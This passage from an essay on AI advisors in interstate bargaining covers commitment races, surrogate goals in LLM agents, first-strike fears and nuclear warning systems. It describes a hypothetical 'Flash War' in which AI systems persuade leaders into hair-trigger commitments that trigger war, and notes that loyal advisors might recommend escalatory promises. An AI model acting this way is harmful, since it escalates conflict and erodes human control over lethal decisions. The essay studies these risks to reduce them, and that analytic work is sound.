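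In his example, one state makes demands on two issues, and its rival decides which to concede. The first state then decides whether to fight. Peace is worth 50 to each side if it gets its way on both issues, and war is worth 20. The demanding state loses 35 if it fails to get its way on an issue it considers important, and 5 on a minor one, so it will fight only over an important issue. The rival loses 15 by conceding an important issue and 5 by conceding a minor one. For each side, each issue has a 60% chance of being important.

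Suppose only the first issue is important to the demanding state. If it says so, the rival concedes that issue and the demanding state gets 45. If it claims that both are important, the rival concedes both 64% of the time and otherwise concedes nothing, which leads to war. Exaggerating gets the demanding state only about 39 on average, so it does better by telling the truth.

With Trager's numbers, talking first reduces the chance of war from about 50% to 13%. The talks do not reveal everything, because a state that considers neither issue important still bluffs by demanding both. War also remains possible when both issues are important to both sides.

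At their 1961 meeting in Vienna, President Kennedy wanted to convince the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev that the United States would make no concessions in Berlin. He told Khrushchev that they were not then talking about Laos, which the two sides were still negotiating over. A loyal AI advisor could help a leader choose which demands to drop to make the rest more believable.

As Trager notes, the political scientist James Morrow argued in 1992 that offering to link issues in a trade may signal weakness as well as willingness to compromise. If A offers the valley before B has asked for anything, B may conclude that A is afraid to fight, and so demand more. A neutral mediator could reduce this problem by proposing the trade, so that neither side has to make the first offer.

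### Lotteries and taking turns

If no payment or trade is acceptable, the rivals could toss a coin for the shrine. Each would get 50 on average, compared with 40 from war. Powell uses this argument to show that an indivisible prize does not by itself rule out a deal. War is already a kind of lottery, but a destructive one, so both sides would do better with a peaceful lottery at the same odds. If A had an 80% chance of winning the war, the lottery could give A an 80% chance of getting the shrine.

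The difficulty is that the loser of the toss has nothing and could still expect 40 from a war, so it has reason to fight. Powell compares the lottery to binding arbitration, which saves both parties the cost of a court case but is of little use if the loser can go to court anyway. He concludes that indivisible stakes are a commitment problem, which leaves two basic obstacles to a deal instead of Fearon's three. The rivals would therefore need the devices for binding a state to its promises here too.

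The rivals must also roughly agree on the odds, because a disagreement large enough to rule out every division would also rule out every lottery. Good forecasting could help them agree, and cryptography could provide a draw that neither side could rig.

Public acceptance of lotteries may be a harder problem. According to Fearon, Mafia bosses appear to have used them to divide construction contracts among families and so avoid internal wars. A president would find it much harder to justify losing a holy city in a random draw.

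Taking turns gives the losing side less reason to fight, because it only has to wait. A and B might each hold the shrine in alternate years. But whichever side held it could fortify it and refuse to leave, so the agreement could break down at each handover. Taking turns also works badly for things that the holder can use up or permanently change, such as an oil field or an old building that one side wants to demolish.

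### Are some stakes really indivisible?

Payments and lotteries treat the shrine as something with a price, but believers may not see it that way. In *War on Sacred Grounds*, Hassner (2025) argues that holy places are especially prone to conflict because they are valuable to religious and political leaders but cannot be divided. The book's cases include Jerusalem and Ayodhya in India, where competing Hindu and Muslim claims led to the destruction of a mosque in 1992.

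In summaries of his work on a page titled *holy places*, Hassner calls optimism about sharing sacred sites "dangerously misguided" and finds exceptions only at small folk sites that matter little to the wider religion. But he describes successful compromises in Jerusalem in 1967 and Mecca in 1979. He uses the Mecca case, a hostage crisis at Islam's holiest site, to illustrate the value of working with religious authorities who can interpret the rules about what may happen there.

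Goddard (2006), in *Uncommon Ground*, argues that territory becomes indivisible because of how leaders justify their claims to it. They choose arguments to win support, but those arguments can leave them unable to recognise any part of the other side's claim. In Ulster, she argues, indivisibility resulted from how politicians fought for support over Irish self-rule and was not inevitable.

An advisor could help before rivals commit to positions that rule out compromise. A leader who demands safe access for pilgrims can later accept several arrangements, while one who has promised eternal sovereignty can accept only one. However, a loyal advisor might recommend that promise because it strengthens the leader's bargaining position. If both rivals follow good advice of this kind, they could end up with claims that neither can abandon.

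The political scientist Monica Toft has argued that a stake people have made indivisible works just like a naturally indivisible one unless beliefs are easy to change. In *Why Sacred Lands Are Not Indivisible*, Sosis accepts that beliefs are hard to change and that people can rarely divide sacred things with clear boundaries, such as temples and prayer beads. But he argues that sacred land is more abstract. Believers' idea of it may bear little resemblance to any actual border, so they can give up some of the ground while keeping the idea whole.

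Sosis points out that Israeli governments from 1972 onward declared Gaza eternally united with Israel, yet Israel transferred governance of the territory to the Palestine Liberation Organization in 1993 and removed its settlers in 2005. During the first Gulf War, Saudi Arabia reluctantly admitted Jewish American soldiers despite a religious ban, and their identity tags read "Protestant B".

These cases suggest that leaders and advisors should not take every claim of indivisibility literally. They are less useful for the shrine, because Sosis counts houses of worship among the things that are hard to divide.

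### When an offer of money backfires

Experiments with Israelis and Palestinians provide the clearest evidence that payments can fail. In *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) surveyed 601 Jewish settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with Hamas or Islamic Jihad. Everyone opposed the proposed compromises, and 46% of the settlers and 54% of the students also refused to trade the issue away however much their people would gain. The researchers called them moral absolutists.

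The researchers randomly gave each person one of three versions of a hypothetical peace deal. In the first version shown to settlers, Israel would give up 99% of the West Bank and there would be two states. The second added a billion dollars a year from the United States for 100 years. The third had no money, but the Palestinians would give up their claimed right of return, which is sacred to them.

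Adding money or another material benefit made the deals more acceptable to people who were not absolutists, but increased anger and support for violent opposition among those who were. Psychologists call this kind of offer a taboo trade-off, because accepting it means exchanging something sacred for something ordinary.

The third version had the opposite effect on absolutists. The odds of intense support for a violent response fell by three-quarters among settlers when the Palestinians also made a sacred concession. The odds of intense anger fell by about half among Palestinian students when Israel made one. These concessions did not make people more confident that the deal would bring peace, so the change probably did not come from expecting a better result.

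In the shrine example, raising the payment from 40 to 60 could make B less willing to accept. An advisor that measured everything in money would wrongly recommend the increase. A better advisor might suggest an apology, or suggest that A give up a sacred claim of its own. Ginges and colleagues quote a Hamas spokesman who asked for an Israeli apology for 1948 before any talks about refugees, and a retired Israeli general who wanted Hamas to recognise Israel's right to exist first. Neither side would have to give up land or money to make such a statement, but each would find its own very hard to make.

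The study is a limited guide to diplomacy because the deals were hypothetical and the researchers measured feelings and support for violence, not what leaders would sign. The public in most disputes also includes both kinds of people. A payment might win over one group while enraging the other, so a leader would have to know how large and how violent the second group was. *What Sustains Wars*, a later review of research on people's willingness to fight, draws the stronger conclusion that businesslike negotiation would probably fail in such conflicts. The Gaza withdrawal suggests that this conclusion is too general.

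### What AI negotiators can do now

Early evidence that AI could help people find common ground came from the Habermas Machine, a system that researchers at Google DeepMind described in *Science* in 2024. Small groups of people in Britain wrote down their opinions on political questions. A language model drafted statements that the whole group might support, predicted how each member would rank them, and revised the leading one based on the members' criticism. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards. But the participants had little to gain by hiding their views or walking away.

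Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* says this result suggests that quick AI facilitation is already feasible, and notes that language models have improved in the two years since. It also proposes a more ambitious system for automated negotiation. Each party's AI delegate would learn what the party wanted and ask about anything important that it couldn't predict. The delegates would talk through a neutral AI mediator, which would have access to both sides' secrets, look for deals and send proposals back for the people to approve.

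Forethought accepts that parties would sometimes gain by misleading the mediator, but hopes for a design in which they rarely would. It also says that the security needed for high-stakes talks does not exist yet, and suggests starting with small matters, such as the temperature of an office. The same tools could help criminals or coup plotters reach secret agreements, so easier deals are not always good for everyone else.

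*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) reports on an international competition in which people wrote instructions for AI agents, which then bargained with each other more than 100,000 times. Warm agents reached deals more often, which helped them create more value when there were several issues to trade. Dominant agents, though, took a larger share when they reached a deal. A state's advisor would face the same choice between making a deal more likely and getting more from it.

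Such contests assign points to each possible term, so the organisers can calculate how much value the agents missed. The supply negotiations that Liang and Xu ran also had payoffs set in advance. Nobody can score a government's options this way, because ministers may disagree about what the valley is worth, or not know what they think until they see an offer. An advisor might therefore spend more effort questioning its own side than searching for packages of terms.

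In July 2025, climate negotiators from nine African countries used AI in Bonn to set priorities and find shared positions. In an article for the World Economic Forum, the start-up that ran the trial wrote that 91% of those who gave feedback had found insights they would otherwise have missed, and that the reported time spent on coordination fell by 60%. The participants were preparing for talks, not bargaining with an enemy, so the trial shows that diplomats will use AI to manage a long agenda, but not that AI can help settle a dispute that could lead to war.

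### When a longer agenda makes things worse

*Negotiation arithmetic* (Sebenius, 1983) found that adding issues can create or enlarge the set of acceptable deals, but can also shrink or destroy it. Adding an issue can also benefit only the stronger side. If A controls B's gas supply, A might bring gas into the talks to force B to give up the shrine without getting anything in return.

One difficult issue can also hold up all the others. Trager recounts that a dispute over whether prisoners could choose not to return home played a large part in delaying a settlement of the Korean War for two years. In 1812, President Madison demanded that Britain lift its trade restrictions and stop forcing American sailors into its navy. Britain gave way on trade, but he still went to war. An advisor might therefore recommend removing the difficult issue from the talks, although its principal would then have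 one less thing to trade.

Longer treaties also have more room for hidden terms. Suppose each clause has a 1% chance of containing a harmful loophole that B's advisor misses. The chance that the treaty contains at least one is then about 10% with 10 clauses and 63% with 100. This gives the side with the weaker advisor another reason to prefer a short text.

Linkage also complicates enforcement. In the trade of the shrine for the valley, it gives each side something to lose, since A could threaten to take back the valley if B attacked the shrine. But if a flood delayed the handover of the valley, B might suspect bad faith and block the road to the shrine, so a minor problem could threaten the whole settlement. The advisors could write rules for such cases in advance, for example by letting B withhold only as much as it had lost from the delay. They would find it harder to foresee changes in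 what the parties value, such as the discovery of oil in the valley a year after A gave it away.

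## Could well-advised rivals commit themselves to incompatible demands?

Rivals may also miss a good deal because each has already promised to refuse it. If A's leader vows never to accept less than 60 of a prize worth 100, B may give way. But if B's leader has made the same vow, no division can satisfy both. This can happen even if neither side has secrets about its strength, both would keep a treaty they signed, and the prize is easy to split, so it falls outside Fearon's list of obstacles.

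### Hard and soft demands

Suppose A and B are dividing a prize of 100, and each must commit at the same time to a hard demand of 60 or a soft demand of 40. Two hard demands lead to a conflict that leaves each side with 10, while two soft demands lead to an even split. The table lists A's payoff first, then B's.

| | B demands 60 | B demands 40 |
|---|---|---|
| A demands 60 | 10, 10 | 60, 40 |
| A demands 40 | 40, 60 | 50, 50 |

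If B is hard, A gets 40 by being soft and 10 by being hard. If B is soft, A gets 60 by being hard and 50 by being soft. Game theorists call this kind of game Chicken, after the contest in which two drivers race toward each other and the one who swerves loses.

If A thinks B will make a hard demand with probability q, a hard demand is worth 60 − 50q to A and a soft one 50 − 10q. These are equal when q is 25%. So if each side makes a hard demand a quarter of the time, neither can gain by changing its behaviour. Game theorists call this a mixed equilibrium. Conflict then follows in one case in sixteen, and each side gets 47.5 on average instead of the 50 from an even split.

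The result can be much worse if the advisors misjudge each other. If each thinks there is only a 20% chance that the other side will make the hard demand, both will recommend making it themselves, because it seems to be worth 50 and the soft demand 48, and conflict is then certain. Each advisor needed to know what the other side was about to choose, so better intelligence about the rival's army would not have helped.

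A side can avoid this guesswork by committing first. If B sees that A has already committed to demanding 60, B's best option is to accept 40. But B has the same reason to hurry, and if each commits before hearing the other's announcement, they fight. Clifton links this danger to what other writers call the "commitment races problem".

### Why stronger commitments don't solve the problem

Devices that bind a state to its promises could avert a preventive war, but here the binding causes the conflict. Suppose that when both sides demand 60, there is some chance that their commitments hold and they fight. Otherwise, both relent and split the prize evenly.

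| Chance that the commitments hold | How often each side demands 60 | Chance of conflict |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | Always | 0% |
| 10% | Always | 10% |
| 25% | Always | 25% |
| 50% | 50% of the time | 12.5% |
| 100% | 25% of the time | 6.25% |

When commitments are weak, both sides make hard demands because bluffing carries little risk. Somewhat stronger commitments cause more of these bluffs to end in fights. Leaders become more careful only once incompatible demands are likely to lead to a fight, and even perfect commitments leave some risk of one.

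Stronger commitments can also make threats more common. Suppose A wants 10 from B and could threaten an attack that would leave A 20 worse off. If nothing binds A, B knows that A would not carry out the threat, so A has no reason to make it. If A can bind itself and thinks B is 80% likely to give in, A expects an average net gain of 4 from the threat (8 minus 4). A will then make the threat, and it will have to attack one time in five.

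Letting the advisors inspect each other's commitments would help a side that had not yet committed itself. But Clifton argues that even with excellent tools for commitment and disclosure, agents will sometimes have to commit while unsure what others will do. For example, if both sides write programs that read each other's code, each must still decide how much its program will demand.

### A longer list of causes

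Clifton's taxonomy, published by the research organisation Center on Long-Term Risk, extends Fearon's list. It covers conflicts between rational agents when another outcome would have been better for all of them. Clifton argues informally that the taxonomy is complete, apart from a few implausible cases.

The taxonomy separates conflicts that can occur in equilibrium from conflicts that require at least one side to misjudge the other's strategy. In equilibrium, each side correctly anticipates the other's strategy and responds as well as it can.

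| Cause of conflict | Can it occur in equilibrium? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Private information that a side can't or won't disclose | Yes | A makes a large demand without knowing B's resolve |
| No way to commit to a deal | Yes | A can't promise not to exploit its future strength |
| An indivisible prize and no way to draw lots | Yes | Neither side will share a shrine |
| Both sides settle into a bad outcome when a better one is also stable | Yes | Each side arms only because it expects the other to |
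| Miscoordination | No | Both demand 60, and each expects the other to accept 40 |
| Fear that the rival punishes cooperation | No | A refuses every deal because it thinks offering one would provoke B |

Clifton considers the last cause implausible. Miscoordination seems much more likely, since it requires only that each side be too confident that the other will yield. Even leaders who never chose a commitment will behave as though they had bound themselves to incompatible demands if both would rather punish the other indefinitely than accept less than they think they deserve.

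### Is loyalty to each side enough?

Center on Long-Term Risk's *When is intent alignment sufficient or necessary to reduce AGI conflict?* (2022) argues that AIs aligned with their own overseers could still end up in conflicts those overseers would not endorse. An AI may be trying to help but lack the skills to cooperate, or misunderstand what its overseers want from a bargain. For instance, it might learn from decisions a leader made in anger and take a harder position than the leader would support after calmer thought.

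Loyal AI systems might make a disastrous commitment before they were capable enough to work out for themselves how to avoid conflict. Clifton therefore suggests an "overseer's manual" on which kinds of reasoning about commitments people should encourage or discourage in their AI. The aim would be for the AI to start out reasoning well enough to improve its own bargaining without first making a catastrophic commitment.

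A more specific version of this disagreement appeared in the comments on an essay by the researcher Andrew Critch, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). The essay tells several stories in which AI leads to human extinction without any single person or machine causing it. In one of them, "Flash War", military AI systems make hair-trigger commitments.

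A reader proposed a version of this story in which the systems are mostly aligned and everyone believes at each step that they are serving their own side well. Leaders hand over military decisions because they wrongly believe that their AI is extremely good at making them. The AI systems tell the leaders about their commitments and sincerely persuade them that committing is the best strategy. The commitments then trigger a war, which the leaders don't stop, either because it moves too fast or because they think the AI is still best placed to fight it.

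Another reader found it implausible that leaders would hand control so completely and irreversibly to such incompetent systems. An AI powerful enough to launch nuclear weapons without human direction should not be terrible at forecasting the risk. Bargaining problems might still destroy both sides, but the AI should have given its leaders a realistic warning of the danger. The reader thought the United States and China might knowingly take enormous risks even with aligned advisors, but probably wouldn't.

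The first reader answered that leaders might see an AI do well in many other fields and assume it was equally good at this one. Competition could push them to use it before they had tested it properly, and governments have trusted overconfident military bureaucracies before.

The earlier game partly supports the argument about forecasting. If conflict would leave each side with −1,000 instead of 10, each would make the hard demand less than 1% of the time in the mixed equilibrium, and conflict would follow in about one case in 11,000. An advisor that made the scale of the disaster clear could therefore make conflict much less likely.

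But this calculation assumes that each side correctly estimates how often the other will take a hard line. If A's advisor concludes that B is almost certain to give in because the war would be so terrible, A will demand 60, and B's advisor may reason the same way. A superintelligent advisor should understand this danger, but it would still have to predict another superintelligence that was trying to predict it.

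### A fallback when demands clash

Rivals could attach conditions to their commitments. Clifton suggests layers of conditional commitments, in which parties whose demands are incompatible at one level move to another bargaining process instead of fighting. A might commit to demanding 60 unless B has done the same, in which case both would take the dispute to an arbitrator. If their demands about the arbitrator were also incompatible, they could move to a third process, and so on.

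In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024), DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé describe a similar step, which they call renegotiation, for computer programs. Each side's program first works out what its original demand would lead to. If the demands would clash and both programs allow renegotiation, the programs switch to an outcome at least as good for both sides as the clash.

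For any given pair of demands, renegotiation can't leave either side worse off. But the prospect of renegotiation may change what the sides demand. Suppose that a clash now leads to slow arbitration that leaves each side with 30 instead of 10. Hard demands are now less risky, so in the new mixed equilibrium each side makes them half the time instead of a quarter of the time. Clashes rise from one case in sixteen to one in four, and each side's average falls from 47.5 to 45.

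In this game, an equal fallback makes the sides better off only if it gives each more than 47.5. To benefit from a smaller fallback, they would have to make clashes less harmful without making hard demands more attractive.

### Surrogate goals

A surrogate goal is meant to reduce the harm to the target when a threat is carried out. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two businesses. Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Bob gives his AI agent a surrogate goal, so that it cares as much about Alice burning $100 as about her spending it on those advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead, which costs her the same and is just as likely to work. If Bob's agent refuses and she carries out this threat, Bob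 loses nothing.

If A and B were states, B might have an AI that treats missiles fired into an empty part of the ocean as just as bad as the same missiles fired at a power station. Unlike a policy of never giving in, this surrogate goal would not hurt A, because A would keep its chance of winning a concession. B also wouldn't need to estimate whether A was likely to make a threat, as it would if it tried to buy A off in advance.

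A has to believe that B's AI cares about the surrogate, and even then A has no reason to prefer the harmless threat, since both should work equally well. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest making the AI slightly less willing to give in to threats against the original target. But a rival who ignored or misunderstood the arrangement might still threaten the power station, and B's AI would then be more likely to refuse when refusing was dangerous.

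The researchers tested whether language models could adopt money burning as a surrogate. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat, an equally costly threat to burn money and a pointless threat, such as to spend $100 baking pineapple pizzas. A model passed if it gave in to the money-burning threat as often as it would have to the ordinary one.

Instructing a model to adopt the goal worked poorly. Further training on examples worked much better, and so did a method with three separate steps. The model first checks whether a message contains a surrogate threat, then translates any such threat into the ordinary threat it stands for, and finally responds to the translation in a new session, with no sign that the original threat was harmless. The separation matters because a model given signs that no real harm would follow might be less likely to give in.

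The three-step method also had the fewest side effects. In situations where money might burn but nobody was making a threat, it changed the models' choices by roughly 1 to 5 percentage points, compared with about 9 for the trained models. The experiments used older models such as GPT-4 and only let them give in or refuse. A state has other options. B might shoot down missiles aimed at its power station, and it is unclear what would be an equivalent response to missiles aimed at the ocean.

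A surrogate goal also works only if the AI makes the decision. If the AI only advises, B's leader knows that missiles in the ocean do no damage and will not give up territory to prevent them. A will expect this and threaten the power station. Even if the AI has the authority to concede, B's leader will be tempted to overrule it whenever the threat is harmless.

### Improvements that don't depend on who would win the standoff

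Surrogate goals are one kind of safe Pareto improvement, an idea Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced in 2022. A Pareto improvement makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. It is safe if this holds whatever the parties would otherwise have done, given mild assumptions about how they play.

Rivals need such a guarantee because they may disagree about what would happen without a deal. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) gives the example of deciding whether Alice and Bob should play Chicken or receive $5 each. The better choice depends on how they would play Chicken. In the game over 100, if A and B each expect the other to back down, both expect to get 60 and will refuse an even split. Each also has reason to claim that it expects this even if it doesn't.

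In Oesterheld and Conitzer's scheme, the principals let representatives play for them and jointly agree to change the representatives' goals. For example, A and B could tell their AI delegates to keep both armies at home but to treat a deadlock as no better than war. Suppose a deadlock really leaves each side with 30, but the delegates count it as 10. They still bargain hard only a quarter of the time, and each side's average rises from 47.5 to 48.75. The arbitration also gave each side 30, but the average fell to 45 because the sides knew that a clash had become less harmful.

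In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) object that this scheme requires a great deal of transparency. Each side must confirm that the other's representative follows the altered goals, which seems impossible if the decision is made in a leader's mind. So they looked for promises that an observer could check just by watching what the parties do.

In one example, two countries dispute part of a seaway that melting ice has opened. Each can claim that part by sending its navy or by making a diplomatic announcement. If only one sends its navy, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both make announcements, they share control and each gets 2. If both send their navies, they go to war and each gets −10.

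The countries agree to write "navy" or "announcement" on paper and reveal their choices at the same time. A rule fixed in advance then determines what they actually do. If only one wrote "navy", it still gets 5 on average, but the other now gets 2. The extra value comes from a lottery over who will control the whole seaway, including waters that neither country would normally dare to claim from the other. If both wrote "announcement", each now gets 3.2, and if both wrote "navy", a lottery sometimes replaces the war with joint control.

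Each new payoff is meant to be 0.6 times the old one plus 2, so the countries' incentives have the same structure as before. They should therefore make the same choices, and every result is at least as good for both countries as it was under the old payoffs. No one has to inspect a mind or a model, but the countries must still abide by the lottery, even when the result is war.

This method doesn't work for the game over 100. Every peaceful outcome already uses the whole prize, so one side can gain only if the other loses. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, propose bringing in an outside investor. If both sides wrote "hard", they would stay at peace, keep 10 each and pay the remaining 80 to the investor. Both write "hard" in one case in sixteen, so that promise is worth 5 on average. If the investor pays 5 for it in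 advance and the sides share the money, each averages 50, the same as under an even split.

Rival states would find this hard to arrange. If both made hard demands, they would rather keep the 80 than hand it to the investor, so someone would have to be able to force them to pay. The investor would also profit from a clash, so the scheme fails if the investor can influence what the states choose.

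Rivals must also agree on which safe improvement to use. Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested several methods on randomly generated games and found that allowing payments between the players made safe improvements more common and more valuable. But payments also tended to make it harder to choose among the improvements, because the players could use payments to shift gains from one to the other. A and B could therefore commit to incompatible demands about how to share the gains, and if neither gave way, they would play the original game.

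## Would AI advice on both sides leave less time in a crisis?

Arbitration, renegotiation and other ways of handling incompatible demands take time, and a side that expects a surprise attack may not wait for them. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), the economist Thomas Schelling asked whether two rational rivals could end up at war because each feared the other would attack out of fear. Faster advice could increase this danger if the rivals use it to prepare attacks, or reduce it if they use it to check warnings.

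### When striking first pays

Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 100, war would cost each of them 10, and whoever attacks first has an 80% chance of winning. Attacking now would get A 70 on average (80 minus 10), so A will hold back only if a deal gives it at least 70. B could also attack first, so it needs 70 too. Together they need 140, but the prize is worth only 100, so no division will keep the peace, even if neither side has secrets and their power isn't changing.

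In earlier examples, the two sides' true chances of winning added up to 100%. Here they add up to 160%, because each side's chance is for a war that it starts.

| First striker's chance of winning | Cost to each side | Each side needs at least | Is a deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10 | 70 | No |
| 70% | 10 | 60 | No |
| 60% | 10 | 50 | Only an even split |
| 55% | 10 | 45 | Yes |
| 80% | 40 | 40 | Yes |

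The last two rows show two ways to restore a deal. One is to make striking first less useful, for example by hiding missiles in submarines. Schelling argued in *Meteors, Mischief, and War* that forces able to survive an attack insure against wars started by a false alarm or by one side's rush to strike first. The other way is for war to be so destructive that even the side that strikes first loses a great deal, as it would if its victim could still retaliate with nuclear weapons.

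Leaders may also overestimate the advantage of striking first. Brookings' *Artificial intelligence, international security, and the risk of war* warns that AI could make it seem possible to eliminate a rival's leadership quickly. It lists wars that leaders started because they expected to win quickly, including Germany's attack on France in 1914 and Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022. If both leaders thought the first striker had an 80% chance of winning and the true figure was 55%, honest advisors could make a deal possible just by correcting them.

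### How fear spreads

Suppose the first striker has only a 55% chance of winning. An even split gives each side 50 and a successful surprise attack is worth 45 on average, so both prefer peace. But a side that waits and is hit first expects only 35, while one that attacks at the same moment as its rival expects 40. A leader therefore does better by attacking if the chance that the rival is about to attack is above 50%.

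Some leaders would attack at a lower probability of being attacked themselves, because they think a surprise attack would hurt them more. Suppose neither side knows which kind of leader the other has, but both know how common each kind is.

| Kind of leader | How common | Attacks if the chance of being attacked is at least |
|---|---|---|
| Reckless | 10% | 0% |
| Nervous | 20% | 10% |
| Wary | 30% | 30% |
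| Calm | 40% | 50% |

If 10% of leaders are reckless enough to attack, that risk is enough to make nervous leaders attack too. The chance of an attack is then 30%, which makes wary leaders attack and raises it to 60%. Calm leaders then attack as well, and war is certain. Schelling called this kind of compounding a "multiplier" effect. If only 5% of leaders were reckless, nervous leaders would have no reason to attack and the fear might not spread.

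A small error about the other side's intentions can therefore have a large effect. Advisors that correctly lowered both sides' estimates from 10% to 5% could prevent a war. But A's advisor can't do this just by saying that A's leader is calm, since A could send the same message if its leader weren't.

### Racing the other side's advisor

Suppose each side has asked its advisor for a plan to disable the other's forces. A finished plan would raise the first striker's chance of winning from 55% to 80%. It works only as a surprise, so the side that gets it will use it immediately rather than reveal it by making new demands. Both advisors will finish tonight, and each is equally likely to finish first.

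If B waits, it has an even chance of getting 70 from its own attack or 10 from being attacked by A, an average of 40. If it attacks today with its existing plans, it gets 45. A reasons the same way, and each has even more reason not to wait if it expects the other to attack today. They therefore fight today, although neither is behind and an even split would give each of them 50.

This is a faster version of the commitment problem behind preventive war. When planners took months to prepare such an attack, the other side had time to move its submarines, negotiate or find out what was happening. If advisors can do the work in hours, those remedies have to be just as fast. An advisor could help by searching for weaknesses in its own side's forces and fixing them before the rival's advisor found them. If both advisors did this well, neither could produce the winning plan.

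Faster advice also gives leaders more time when they need to check a warning. Suppose a leader is warned of a missile attack and has ten minutes to decide whether to launch their own missiles before the attack might destroy them. If human analysts need twenty minutes to check the warning, the leader must decide without their answer. An AI that can check it in one minute leaves the leader nine minutes to think about the answer.

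The check matters most during a crisis. Suppose a warning system detects 99% of real attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000. In calm times, when the daily chance of an attack might be 1 in 10,000, an alarm has about a 9% chance of being real. If a crisis raises the daily chance to 1 in 100, the same alarm has about a 91% chance of being real. A second, independent check that is right 99% of the time and finds no attack would lower that to about 9%.

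The second check would be much less useful if it relied on the same faulty satellite. Better judgement can also do only so much with a given set of sensors. Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* points out that a warning system can mistake an attacking plane for a seagull or a seagull for an attacking plane. On a fixed budget, reducing one of these errors generally increases the other. AI could reduce both, but leaders would still have to choose how much evidence to require before acting, and fear of a first strike pushes them to require less.

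### The Soviet false alarm of 1983

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, the Soviet Union's satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He thought a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. Sunlight reflected from clouds had triggered the satellites' sensors, which were designed to detect the heat of rocket engines.

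A good AI advisor could have helped Petrov. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes how AI could compare a suspected launch's infrared signature with those of known missiles and look for unusual sensor readings that suggest a fault. In 2024, the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to rule out false missile tracks. Such a system might have traced the 1983 alarm to sunlight within seconds, giving Petrov evidence to show his superiors instead of a guess.

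But Petrov prevented a possible disaster by doubting a machine, and AI may make people less willing to do that. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro gave 3,132 people difficult questions that they could decline to answer, chosen because the AI's advice on them was wrong. With the AI available, participants almost never declined. They were right about a third as often as people without it, and nearly twice as confident. Rewards for accuracy and penalties for mistakes helped, but participants with the AI still declined far less often than people without it.

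The experiment shows what happens when the AI is wrong, which should be less common with a superintelligent advisor. But officers would get even less practice disagreeing with a very reliable advisor, and they might miss the rare case in which it had bad data. AI can also be the source of an alarm. In *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War — and No One Seems to Care*, Biddle (2026) describes a recent scare between the two countries as a more urgent danger than the technology industry's imagined doomsdays.

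### Too much information

*AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (Slovic and Lin 2026, *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*) argues that current AI could cause a nuclear war even if humans remain nominally in charge. Warnings, images and reports can now arrive faster than leaders can absorb them. Some will be false, but accurate information can also mislead people who lack the context to interpret it. In one of the article's hypothetical cases, AI correctly detects that mobile missile launchers are moving, and a worried official has to guess why.

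A superintelligent advisor could reduce the overload by reading everything and reporting only what matters, along with its confidence and other possible explanations for the launchers' movement. The leader would then depend on the advisor's choice of what to leave out, with no time to check it. An aligned advisor would try to include what the leader would want to know, which partly solves this problem.

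Speed would also let an advisor present more options. Slovic and Lin report a survey of nearly 3,000 American adults suggesting that a longer list can make a terrible option more attractive. Participants imagined a winnable ground war against Iran that a nuclear strike on a city could end sooner, without any more American troops being killed.

| What participants could choose instead of the ground war | Support for a nuclear strike |
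|---|---|
| A strike killing 100,000 civilians | 31.6% |
| A strike killing 2 million civilians | 27.6% |
| Either strike, shown side by side | 40%, including 5.1% for the larger one |

People who saw a single option were almost as willing to kill 2 million civilians as 100,000. Seeing both options together led most people to reject the larger strike, but it also made the smaller one look moderate. All the participants had explicit casualty estimates, so accurate information did not prevent either effect. An AI advisor could account for this by presenting each option in several ways, or by checking whether a leader's preference changes when the worst option is removed.

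### Advising, recommending and delegating

In Petrov's position, an AI could have reported that the alarm was probably false, recommended waiting for radar, or made the decision itself. These roles leave humans with progressively less control. An officer who receives a report must still work out what to do, while one who receives a recommendation can simply agree. An AI with authority to launch can act without anyone's agreement.

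Governments have mostly focused on keeping the decision to use nuclear weapons with people rather than machines. According to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan have all promised this in some form. Israel and North Korea are the only nuclear-armed states that have not. Presidents Biden and Xi also agreed to keep AI out of nuclear launch decisions, and *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (Chatham House, 2025) suggests extending that agreement to every nuclear-armed state.

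These promises leave room for AI to influence everything before the final decision. In *AI and the absurdity of nuclear deterrence* (2026, republished by nuclear-news), the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons finds no government that advocates letting AI decide on a launch, but notes that armed forces already use AI to identify missile launches, analyse sensor data and model escalation. Experts quoted by Al-Sibai in *Experts Concerned AI Is Going to Start a Nuclear War* fear that the use of AI will gradually expand until either AI controls the weapons or leaders rely on its guidance so much that they launch when it tells them to.

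Agahi's example from conventional war is the 2026 war against Iran, in which the US military used AI to identify potential targets, greatly reducing the time needed to choose them. On 28 February, a strike on an elementary school in Minab killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. Agahi treats the strike as a warning about relying on AI assessments without properly verifying the intelligence behind them. A person who has only seconds to approve each target has little chance to exercise control, even if the decision is formally theirs.

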